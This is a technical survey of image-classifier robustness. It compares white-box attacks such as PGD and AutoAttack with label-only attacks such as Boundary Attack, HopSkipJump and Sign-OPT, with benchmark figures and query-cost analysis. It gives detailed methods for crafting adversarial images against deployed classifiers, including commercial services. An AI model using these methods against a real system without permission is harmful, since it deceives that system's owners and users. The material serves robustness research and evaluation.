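# Standard and adversarially trained image classifiers under attacks that see only the predicted label

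## Robust accuracy, label-only attackers and the white-box yardstick

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary photographs, but they are easy to fool. A change too small for most people to notice can make a conventionally trained network misclassify almost any picture it would otherwise get right. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. Random noise rarely produces one, so researchers search for them with a program called an attack. To measure how robust a network is, a researcher runs an attack on a set of test images and counts those that the network still classifies correctly.

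That count depends on the attack as much as on the network. Some attacks read the network's weights and compute which pixels to change. A hard-label attack can only submit a limited number of images and see the predicted class of each. If 60% of the images are still classified correctly after the attack, the network may be robust to that extent, or the attack may have run out of queries. Telling these apart requires a reference figure from an attack that can read the weights.

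Nearly all the experiments use one of two image collections, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels, with 10,000 photographs set aside for testing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger pictures, which networks usually receive at about 224 × 224 pixels.

### Norms, perturbation limits and adversarial training

An image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these coordinates, and an attack adds a change δ to them. Researchers usually measure the size of δ in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attack counts as successful only if the size of δ is no larger than the perturbation limit, ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual limits are 8/255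 in ℓ∞, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and 0.5 in ℓ2. On ImageNet they are commonly 4/255 and 3.0.

These limits are conventions, and the two norms permit quite different changes. Moving all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 changes the image by 1.74 in ℓ2, more than three times the usual limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 can shift a single colour value by half its range. Robustness in one norm is therefore a poor guide to robustness in the other. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks in several norms, and the network that came first in ℓ∞ came sixteenth in ℓ2.

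A standard network is one that learned from unaltered images only. Training adjusts its weights θ to make a loss L small on average, where L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that process. Its objective is

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

where f_θ is the network, y the correct class of x, and E the average over the training data. It is easiest to take from the inside out. For each training image, the inner maximisation looks for the permitted change that hurts the current network most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on that altered image. Setting ε to zero gives back standard training.

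Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with a short gradient-based attack. The network learns to resist the changes that this attack finds. This does not guarantee that it will resist other changes, so it needs to be tested with attacks that were not used in training. TRADES, a well-known variant of the objective, minimises the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty on how much the network's output changes when the image changes.

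Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models with standard networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On average, the adversarially trained models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images when trained against ℓ∞ changes, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Any comparison between the two kinds of network therefore starts from different clean accuracies.

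### What the attacker sees

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, give a compact way to describe the levels of access. Let F(x) be the list of class probabilities that the network computes, and let c* be the class it predicts for the original image. For an altered image x′ define the margin

S(x′) = ( max over c ≠ c* of F_c(x′) ) − F_c*(x′)

The margin is negative while c* is the most probable class. The attack succeeds when the margin becomes positive, and the images where it is zero form the decision boundary.

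A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of S, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the margin fastest. A score-based attacker sees the probabilities but not the weights, and can still estimate the gradient by comparing S across many pairs of slightly different images. A hard-label attacker sees only the sign of S, which shows whether the prediction changed.

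That last step discards a great deal of information. Around an image that the network classifies with confidence, the sign is the same in every direction, so small probes all return the same answer. The sign becomes informative only at the decision boundary. Hard-label attacks therefore tend to find the boundary first, then search along it for a point nearer the original. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from an image the network already misclassifies, which need not resemble the original, and move it closer to the original. Sign-OPT and RayS search for the direction in which the boundary is closest.

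All of this concerns untargeted attacks, which count any wrong class as a success. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong class, and its success rates cannot be converted to robust accuracy.

Chen and colleagues give practical reasons for studying attacks limited to a few hundred or a few thousand queries, even though a patient attacker could send millions. Online classification services cap the rate of requests; at the time, Google's cloud vision service allowed 1,800 a minute. At that rate, 1,000 queries take about half a minute per image and 40,000 take 22 minutes, so a test on 1,000 images at the larger budget would run for more than 15 days. Services may also charge for each query, so a larger budget costs more for both an attacker and a researcher auditing the service. A hard-label attack also tends to submit long runs of nearly identical images, which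 an operator can detect and block as fraud. Chen and colleagues also suggest using a hard-label attack that needs few queries as a first check on a new defence, since it requires no knowledge of how the defence works.

### Why measured accuracy can only be too high

For each test image x, let δ*(x) be the smallest change that makes the network wrong, with size zero if the network is already wrong. True robust accuracy at limit ε is then

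ρ*(ε) = the share of test images with ‖δ*(x)‖ > ε

This is the quantity everybody wants, and for large networks it is out of reach, because finding δ*(x) means ruling out every smaller change. An attack offers a substitute. It returns some misclassified image at a distance d(x) from the original, or nothing, in which case d(x) counts as infinite. Measured robust accuracy is

ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε

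The attack produces a misclassified image at distance d(x) from x. The nearest misclassified image, at distance ‖δ*(x)‖, cannot be further away, so d(x) ≥ ‖δ*(x)‖. An image that is safe within ε therefore survives the attack, and measured accuracy is never below true accuracy. A successful attack within ε proves that an error exists there, but a failed attack does not prove that there is none, because the attack may have missed it.

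The argument holds for every attack, but only under certain conditions. The first is that the classifier must be deterministic. If a network adds random noise to its input, it may label the same image correctly on one query and incorrectly on the next, so an attack can record a lucky error that would not happen again. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, accepts only models whose output for a given image is fixed.

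The other condition is that both figures refer to the same images. Papers often attack only a subset of the test set to save time. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from the "robustness" software library scores 51.0% under a standard white-box evaluation on the 1,000 images that Scionis and colleagues used. RobustBench lists 49.25% for what appears to be the same network on the full test set. A gap of that size is ordinary sampling error, because near 50% accuracy the standard error is about 1.6 points on 1,000 images and 5 points on 100. So a hard-label result on a small subset can be lower than another paper's white-box figure without contradicting it.

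Extending a run with more queries also cannot raise the measured accuracy, because the attack keeps the closest misclassified image found so far and replaces it only when it finds a closer one. A separate run with a larger budget can give a higher accuracy if its settings or random seed differ. Some attacks also adjust their step sizes to the total budget, so their 1,000-query runs differ from the first 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run.

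Scionis and colleagues offer a rule for saving computation, based on the fact that more computation can only lower a defence's measured accuracy. Their rule is to evaluate a new defence with little computation first, and discard it if its accuracy is already below that of an established rival evaluated with the full amount. This is a sensible way to sort candidates, but it does not quite prove that the rival is more robust, because the rival's score is also an upper bound that a better attack could lower. The same caution applies to any comparison of two networks under one hard-label budget, since both measured accuracies are higher than the true values, and not necessarily by the same amount.

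### From success rates to accuracy

Papers on hard-label attacks often report a success rate where papers on defences report robust accuracy. Usually the authors attack only those images that the network classifies correctly to begin with, and the success rate is the share of these that the attack breaks within ε. Then

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has a clean accuracy of 87.14% on RobustBench. If an attack breaks 30% of the images that the network classifies correctly, the measured robust accuracy is 0.8714 × 0.70, or 61.0%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would give 70%, which is nine points too high. That subtraction is correct when a paper attacks all test images and counts the initial mistakes as successes, so the right calculation depends on which convention the paper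 uses.

Papers also commonly report the median distance, which is the distance within which the attack has found a misclassified neighbour for half the images after a given number of queries. This gives one point on the accuracy curve. If the median over correctly classified images is exactly ε, the success rate at ε is 50% and the measured robust accuracy is half the clean accuracy. A median well above ε shows only that the success rate at ε is below 50%.

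### Gradient attacks, from BIM to AutoAttack

A network can score well under a label-only attack because it is robust or because the attack stopped before finding the adversarial examples. Estimating how much each contributes requires the lowest credible accuracy for the same network, which comes from white-box attacks.

The simplest serious one is the basic iterative method, BIM. In its ℓ∞ form it repeats the step

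x_next = clip( x_now + α · sign( gradient of L at x_now ) )

The gradient shows which direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every value by the same small amount α. Because ℓ∞ measures only the largest change, moving every value by α counts the same as moving one. Clipping then keeps every value within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss despite its name, takes the same steps from a random starting point inside the permitted region. It is often run several times, and any successful run is kept. Under ℓ2, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the total change if it exceeds the limit.

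PGD works by increasing a loss. The obvious choice is the cross-entropy that the network was trained on, but its gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is extremely confident in the correct class, which leaves the attack without a usable gradient. The CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, avoids this by using the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. It is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. This is the margin S on another scale, and its gradient remains usable where the probabilities have saturated.

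For some years a typical paper on a defence reported accuracy under PGD with a number of steps, a step size and a loss of the authors' choosing. A poor choice produced a high accuracy, and a reader had no easy way to see it. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removed the choices. It is a fixed sequence of four attacks:

1. APGD with cross-entropy: a version of PGD that sets its own step size, halving it when progress stalls and resuming from the best point so far.
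2. APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss: the CW margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that a network cannot weaken the attack merely by multiplying all its logits by a constant.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary, or FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified image by treating the decision boundary as locally flat and stepping towards it.
4. Square Attack, a score-based method. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change when the scores move in the attacker's favour.

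An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The first three use gradients in different ways, so when one fails, another often succeeds. Square Attack uses no gradients and is included partly to guard against gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't help an attack find nearby errors.

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a "parameter-free, computationally affordable, and user-independent ensemble of attacks". It replaced PGD alone as the usual test because it is parameter-free and user-independent. This made figures from different papers comparable, and researchers no longer controlled how strong the test of their own defence was. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), a paper on a different route to robustness, still calls it the standard tool.

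### Where the white-box figures stand

RobustBench publishes each network's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its "best known" accuracy, which is lower when somebody has found a stronger attack on that network. The table gives a few of its CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026, in percent, for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
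| Standard network (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES, 2019 (limit 0.031, or about 7.9/255) | 84.92 | 53.08 | 53.08 |
| Stable Neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |

The leader is the network in the last row, which trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The top figure was 65.87% in late 2020, so it has improved since the main hard-label attacks appeared, though slowly of late. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. In the same month, the highest AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 was 62.12%, from a MeanSparse version of a large Swin transformer with 78.80% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the highest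 was 87.28%.

White-box attacks reduce the standard network's accuracy to 0% at 8/255, and RobustBench also reports 0% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. If a hard-label attack leaves such a network with 40% accuracy at either limit, all 40 points come from the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist. The Madry network keeps 44.04% accuracy under white-box attack, so the 61.0% in the earlier example would overstate its true robust accuracy by at least 17 points.

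AutoAttack can miss adversarial images, as any attack can, so its figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The table includes two networks whose accuracy fell below their AutoAttack figures when other attacks were added. For the Stable Neural ODE network, adding adversarial images crafted on a related network cut the accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. MeanSparse takes a trained network and flattens small variations of its internal features around their average, which also flattens the gradients. An attacker can substitute a smoother function for the flattened step when computing gradients, and this lowered the accuracy by about two points, enough to move MeanSparse out of first place. The same substitution lowered the accuracy of an earlier MeanSparse network by about three points, from 72.08% to 68.94%. The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, and the 62.12% that Bunzel reports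 for it comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may well be somewhat too high.

A lower bound on true robust accuracy requires proof. Certification methods prove, for a given image, that no change within ε alters the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have such a proof, so it can never exceed true robust accuracy. For one small network by Zhang and colleagues, RobustBench lists 32.24% certified accuracy and an upper bound of 32.64% under AutoAttack. True robust accuracy lies between the two, a gap of 0.4 points, or about 40 of the 10,000 test images. The stronger networks in the table have no certified bound. The certified network has five layers and was trained specifically to make the proofs possible, and it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

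### How white-box figures move with computation

In a July 2026 paper, Scionis and colleagues directly tested whether more computation would much lower AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy. They assembled ensembles of white-box attacks that search for the smallest successful change to an image, chose the mix of attacks on 17 networks, and checked it on 13 others. The three ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. A query is one forward or one backward pass, so a gradient step uses two queries.

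Under ℓ∞, tripling the computation from 4,000 to 12,000 passes lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of the 30 networks, and most changed by 0.1 points or not at all. AutoAttack remained the stronger of the two attacks, by an average of 0.2 points across the 13 held-out networks.

AutoAttack compared less well in the ℓ2 tests, where the 12,000-pass ensembles beat it by 1.5 points on average on the held-out networks. The largest gap was nearly five points, on an ImageNet network that kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. That network, like every ImageNet network in the study, was trained against ℓ∞ changes. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 changes, the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points, even though all four were among the networks used to tune the ensembles. These results suggest that AutoAttack is close to the best that current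 gradient attacks can do when the test uses the norm the network was trained for, but can overstate robust accuracy by several points when it does not.

These results cover networks with informative gradients. Every attack in the ensembles is gradient-based, and Scionis and colleagues say that they cannot faithfully evaluate a defence that obscures its gradients. RobustBench has an example of what may happen with such a defence. On a network with "k-winners-take-all" activations, which make its output jump abruptly as the image changes, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy, while one run of APGD plus 30 restarts of Square Attack left 7.40%.

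White-box and hard-label budgets, which both run to thousands of queries, are not directly comparable because a backward pass returns far more information than a hard-label query. One backward pass on a CIFAR-10 image returns 3,072 numbers, which give the effect of changing each colour value. A hard-label query returns a class, and an untargeted attack uses only one bit of information from it, whether the class differs from the original. The number of passes AutoAttack makes also varies with the network, because it stops working on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. Among the held-out networks in the ℓ∞ tests, it used 192 passes per image on one with no robustness and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy. A white-box figure that has settled by 4,000 passes is therefore no evidence that a hard-label figure has settled by 4,000 queries.

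## Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on standard networks

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They describe it as the first attack to work on large image classifiers using only predicted labels. It found image changes about as small as those found by good white-box attacks, but needed about 1.2 million queries per image on an ImageNet network. HopSkipJump, published two years later, needs roughly a twentieth to a quarter as many queries as Boundary Attack to get equally close to the original image.

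### Boundary Attack's random walk

Boundary Attack starts from noise. It draws every pixel value at random, and draws again if the network happens to give the noise the same class as the original photograph x. The attack then repeats three operations:

1. Draw a random direction, with an independent Gaussian number for each pixel value, and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from x.
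2. Move the current image in that direction, then correct the result so that its distance from x stays the same. This is a sideways move on a sphere around x. Query the network, and discard the proposal if the original label has come back.
3. If the image is still misclassified, move it a small fraction of the way towards x and query again. Keep the new image if it is misclassified. Otherwise return to the old one.

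The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. Where the decision boundary is almost flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of these moves should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the move, and if half or more do, it lengthens it. It adjusts the inward step in a similar way, using that step's success rate. The inward step has to shrink as the image approaches x, and the attack has converged when the step's length reaches zero.

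Progress is slow because a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary. Only the component perpendicular to the boundary moves the image deeper into the misclassified region and makes room for an inward step. In d dimensions, that component is typically 1/√d of the direction's length, which is 1/55 on CIFAR-10 and 1/388 on ImageNet.

### What it finds when queries are free

Brendel and colleagues compared the untargeted Boundary Attack with white-box attacks on standard networks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 250 ImageNet images. Among the white-box attacks, DeepFool steps repeatedly towards the nearest boundary as if the network were linear, and the Carlini and Wagner attack uses a gradient optimiser to search for the smallest change. The paper reports the median squared change per pixel value. The table converts these medians to ℓ2 distances, assuming pixel values between 0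 and 1, a range inferred from the size of the medians.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 network | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Passes per image on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (white-box) | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 7 forward, 37 backward |
| Carlini and Wagner (white-box) | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 16,000 forward, 16,000 backward |
| Boundary Attack (labels only) | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1,200,000 forward |

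All of these distances are far below the usual limits of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. Boundary Attack found errors very close to the original images using only predicted labels. It did better than the Carlini and Wagner attack, though that attack was run at its default settings and tuning might have closed the gap. The starting point also mattered little in the one case shown, where ten runs on the same image ended at two different changes of similar size.

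These results take many queries, as the last column shows. At the rate limit of Google's service, 1.2 million queries take about 11 hours for one image. Most attackers don't need full convergence, and Brendel and colleagues point out that the changes become nearly invisible much earlier.

The Boundary Attack was also tested on two commercial classifiers from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. A few of the changes were as small as on ImageNet, but most had a mean squared size between 0.001 and 0.01, which means a typical pixel value changed by about 8 to 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. With only a handful of selected pictures and no white-box result for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether these classifiers were more robust or the attack stopped before finding smaller changes that would have worked.

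### HopSkipJump's loop

Chen and colleagues traced part of Boundary Attack's cost to the proposals it throws away. A proposal that restores the original label is useless as a move, but it does reveal that its direction leads back across the boundary. HopSkipJump collects the labels of many small random probes, from both sides of the boundary, and combines them into one direction. Iteration t goes as follows:

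1. Binary search. Take the line between the current misclassified image and x, query its midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. This ends at a point x_t just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
2. Direction estimate. Submit B = 100√t probes x_t + h·u_b, where each u_b is a random direction of length one and h is a very small radius. Let φ_b be +1 if the network misclassifies the probe and −1 if it returns the original label. The estimate is

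v = (1/B) · Σ_b φ_b u_b

3. Step-size search. Move from x_t in the direction of v by the current distance from x divided by √t. If that image has the original label, halve the step until the network misclassifies the result. The next iteration begins there.

The ℓ∞ version differs in its step and its binary search. The step uses only the sign of each coordinate of v, as PGD does with the true gradient. The binary search clips the image to a shrinking box around x instead of moving it along a straight line.

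The binary search has to be extremely fine because the probes are small. In the ℓ2 version it stops at a precision of d^(−3/2) times the distance it started from, which takes 18 queries on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet. The ℓ∞ version takes 24 and 35. The probes' radius h is the distance from x divided by d, and only about 1/√d of that displacement is at right angles to the boundary, which again gives d^(−3/2) times the distance. If x_t were several times further from the boundary than this, nearly all the probes would get the same label and v would be noise. To partly correct for smaller errors, HopSkipJump subtracts the average label from every φ_b before summing, which reduces the noise when one label dominates.

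Chen and colleagues tried radii from a hundredth to a hundred times their own choice, and their choice gave the most accurate directions on average. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) enlarged the radius by several orders of magnitude, made the binary search proportionally coarser, and found almost no effect on the final distances. So the ratio of the radius to the search tolerance seems to matter far more than the radius alone.

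The same paper shows that labeling errors weaken the attack, because its binary search relies on every answer being right. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly replaced 5% of the labels returned by a classifier of handwritten digits. The median distance that HopSkipJump reached, divided by √d, rose from 0.006 to 0.022.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for two classes and with the exact gradient in place of v, the iterations approach a stationary point, where no small move along the boundary brings the image closer to x. Such a point need not be the nearest misclassified image. The proof covers steps that shrink as t^(−q) with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, but the attack uses q = 1/2. In their tests on a CIFAR-10 network, q = 1/2 did better than faster decay, no decay or a constant step.

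### How accurate the estimated direction is

Let g be the direction perpendicular to the boundary at x_t, pointing to the misclassified side. This is the direction of the true gradient, and the closer v is to g, the more effective the step is. Their agreement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one.

The cosine is easy to approximate if the boundary is flat on the scale of the probes and x_t lies exactly on it. We can treat the coordinates of each u_b as d independent standard Gaussians. In high dimensions, this changes little except the length of u_b, which doesn't affect the cosine. We can also choose the axes so that g points along the first.

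If the first coordinate is measured along g, the label φ_b is the sign of the first coordinate of u_b. The first coordinate of φ_b u_b is therefore never negative, and its average is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The sum of φ_b u_b over B probes has a component along g of about B√(2/π).

In the other d − 1 coordinates the label carries no information. Each sum there is pure noise of typical size √B, and together these sums have a length of about √(B(d − 1)). Dividing the part along g by the total length gives

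cos(v, g) ≈ B√(2/π) / √( (2/π)B² + B(d − 1) ) = 1 / √( 1 + π(d − 1)/(2B) ) ≈ 1 / √( 1 + πd/(2B) )

The useful part grows as B and the noise grows only as √B, so more probes always help, but slowly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a more general form of the same formula, which allows for random labels.

On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, 100 probes give an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is about 0.14, an angle of 82 degrees. With 1,000 probes, the cosine is 0.41, or 66 degrees. On ImageNet, where d is 150,528, 100 probes give a cosine of about 0.02, which is almost a right angle. Getting within 45 degrees for a single step takes πd/2 probes, or about 4,800 on CIFAR-10 and 236,000 on ImageNet.

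Probes at right angles to one another do slightly better, because they do not overlap. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected cosine for such probes in a related attack that also sums signed random directions. For large d it is close to √(2B/(πd)). On CIFAR-10 the cosine is again 0.14 at 100 probes, and 0.46 instead of 0.41 at 1,000. On ImageNet the difference is negligible for either number of probes.

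The calculation also gives a rough estimate of how many extra queries Boundary Attack needs because it discards rejected proposals. At B = 100, summing only the half of the probes that the network misclassifies would give a cosine of 0.10 instead of 0.14, the same as halving the number of probes. Discarding therefore accounts for a factor of two in queries, but the measured gap between the attacks is usually much larger. The rest probably comes from the choice of steps. Boundary Attack uses the same step to probe and to move, so the step's length has to suit both purposes. HopSkipJump probes at a tiny radius and can then take a step as long as the whole remaining distance.

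A direction 82 degrees off is accurate enough when the current image is still far from x. Suppose the boundary is flat and the current image is ten times as far from x as the nearest misclassified image. HopSkipJump's first step equals the current distance to x in length. With a cosine of 0.14 (82 degrees), the step and the binary search after it cut the distance by 41%. With a cosine of 0.02, they increase it by 18%, because the sideways noise in the step adds more length than the useful part removes. If the current image is a hundred times as far from x as the nearest misclassified image, even a cosine of 0.02 cuts the distance by about half.

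Poor directions are therefore an efficient use of queries early in a run but not later, which is a reason to let the batches grow with t. Ma and colleagues saw this trade-off in their own attack on an ImageNet network, where smaller batches of probes gave shorter distances at first but longer ones towards the end.

### Five steps for 1,000 queries

The batch sizes determine how far a budget goes. The table gives the first five iterations, with cosines from the formula above.

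| Iteration | Probes | Probes so far | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Cosine, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 141 | 241 | 0.17 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 173 | 414 | 0.19 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 200 | 614 | 0.20 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 224 | 838 | 0.21 | 0.031 |

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, six binary searches add 108 queries and checking the steps adds at least five, for a total of about 950, excluding the few used to find a starting image. A sixth batch of 245 would exceed the 1,000-query limit. HopSkipJump can therefore take only about five gradient steps in 1,000 queries, each roughly 80 degrees from the right direction. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the binary searches use more queries, so it can take only four.

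The attack uses a larger query budget partly for more steps and partly for better ones. By the same count, 5,000 queries allow about 16 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 20,000 allow a little over 40, by which point the cosine has risen to about 0.35.

### Distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on two standard CIFAR-10 networks, a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, using 1,000 correctly classified images spread evenly over the classes. For ImageNet they used a pre-trained 50-layer ResNet and 100 images from ten randomly chosen classes. In the untargeted tests, every attack started from the original image blended with just enough random noise to change the label, and no run exceeded 25,000 queries. The table gives median distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

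| Network and norm | Usual limit | HopSkipJump at 1K / 5K / 20K queries | Boundary Attack at 1K / 5K / 20K queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.023 / 0.008 / 0.005 | 0.127 / 0.105 / 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet, ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.017 / 0.007 / 0.004 | 0.114 / 0.095 / 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.56 / 0.21 / 0.13 | 2.78 / 2.34 / 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.18 / 0.12 | 2.57 / 2.12 / 0.21 |
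| ImageNet ResNet, ℓ∞ | 0.016 | 0.057 / 0.017 / 0.007 | 0.262 / 0.234 / 0.030 |
| ImageNet ResNet, ℓ2 | 3.0 | 9.75 / 2.30 / 0.84 | 36.86 / 31.95 / 2.71 |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet under ℓ∞, about 70% of HopSkipJump's adversarial images were within 8/255 of the originals after 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate. If the network's clean accuracy were 92%, its measured robust accuracy after 1,000 HopSkipJump queries would be about 28%, entirely because the attack was stopped early.

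The artefact is worse with Boundary Attack. Its median distance at 1,000 queries is four times the limit, which puts the measured accuracy above half the clean accuracy, and another 4,000 queries change little. Someone who stopped at 5,000 queries would have little reason to expect the distance to fall more than fivefold by 20,000. Brendel and colleagues designed Boundary Attack for ℓ2 only, so the ℓ2 rows are the fairer comparison. In those rows, HopSkipJump at 5,000 queries already does better than Boundary Attack at 20,000.

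Even with HopSkipJump, a network's measured robustness at a fixed query budget depends on the norm. At 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the attack's median ℓ∞ distances are well within the limit, while its median ℓ2 distances fall on either side of the 0.5 limit. An ℓ2 test at this budget would therefore give these networks a robust accuracy of around half their clean accuracy. The architecture matters much less, since the ResNet and the DenseNet give similar distances throughout.

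Attacks on ImageNet need more queries in both norms. At 1,000 queries the medians are more than three times the limits, so the attacks fail within those limits on more than half of the correctly classified images. By 5,000 queries the ℓ2 median is within its limit and the ℓ∞ median is just outside. Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of pixel values and the smoothness of the boundary explain the slower progress. Their CIFAR-100 results are evidence against the larger number of classes as the cause. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and images of the same size as CIFAR-10, yet its ResNet was easier to fool than the CIFAR-10 one, with a median ℓ2 distance of 0.20 at 1,000 queries.

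Targeted attacks are much slower. On the ImageNet ResNet the targeted ℓ2 median was 72.0 at 1,000 queries and still 10.95 at 20,000.

Ma and colleagues later ran HopSkipJump on 1,000 ImageNet images against several standard networks and found considerably larger distances. On ViT, a transformer, the mean ℓ2 distance was 37.8 at 1,000 queries, 9.0 at 5,000 and 5.6 at 10,000. At the two budgets that both papers report, these means are about four times the medians in the table. The comparison is inexact because a mean gives more weight to images on which the attack progresses slowly, and the network, images and starting points also differed. The 2019 medians come from 100 images and one network, so they may not be typical of ImageNet.

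### How far from the white-box distances

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared targeted HopSkipJump with targeted white-box attacks. The Carlini and Wagner attack reached an average ℓ2 distance of 0.33, and BIM reached an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.014. HopSkipJump matched them with 5,000 to 10,000 queries, and after 20,000 queries its median distances were lower, at 0.21 and 0.010. Comparing medians with averages somewhat favors HopSkipJump, but its distances are clearly in the same range.

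In the untargeted setting, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance after 20,000 queries was 0.13, the same as DeepFool and the fully converged Boundary Attack reached on the CIFAR-10 network of Brendel and colleagues. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the effect of noisy directions more directly with PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump for classifiers that give random answers. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, they compared the label-only attack with a version that used the true gradient in place of every estimated direction, and the two found changes of about the same size. On networks of this size, poor directions seem to increase the number of queries needed without increasing the final distance much.

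The ImageNet comparison in the HopSkipJump paper is less convincing. Chen and colleagues report that 10,000 to 15,000 untargeted queries match the average white-box distances of 0.96 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞, but those averages come from targeted attacks, which are harder. The targeted version of HopSkipJump did not match them within 25,000 queries. DeepFool is a better comparison because it is also untargeted. It reached a median distance of 0.11 on a 50-layer ResNet in 44 passes, and HopSkipJump's distance of 0.84 after 20,000 queries is nearly eight times as large. The ratio is rough because the two papers used different images, but Chen and colleagues also say that HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

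The median distance of 0.84 is well within the ImageNet limit of 3.0, so for at least half the images the shortfall no longer affects measured robust accuracy at 20,000 queries. Any remaining accuracy comes from the images on which the attack is slowest, which the median barely reflects.

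## Sign-OPT and RayS on standard networks

Sign-OPT and RayS search outwards from the original image, x, for the direction in which the label changes soonest. For a direction w, both work with

g(w) = the smallest r > 0 at which the network misclassifies x + r · w/‖w‖

The smallest value of g over all directions is the distance from x to the nearest misclassified image. An attacker who sees only labels can find g(w) by binary search along the ray, and so has a number to minimise. Binary search is reliable only if the label changes once along the stretch being searched. Otherwise, the attack first needs a finer scan along the ray, as Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sign-OPT*. Later attacks have kept this formulation, including the one in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025).

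### The sign of a slope from one query

The boundary is usually smooth, so g changes gradually as the direction w changes, and an attack can follow the slope of g to reduce it. An earlier attack called OPT estimated the slope by comparing g(w) with g(w + h·u), where u is a random direction and h is very small. Each comparison needed a new binary search, which takes tens of queries.

Sign-OPT only finds out whether g rises or falls, and this takes one query. The attack already knows g(w), so it submits the image at that same distance from x along the new direction w + h·u. If the network misclassifies this image, the boundary is nearer in the new direction, so g has fallen and the sign is −1. If the original label comes back, the boundary is further away and the sign is +1. One iteration goes as follows:

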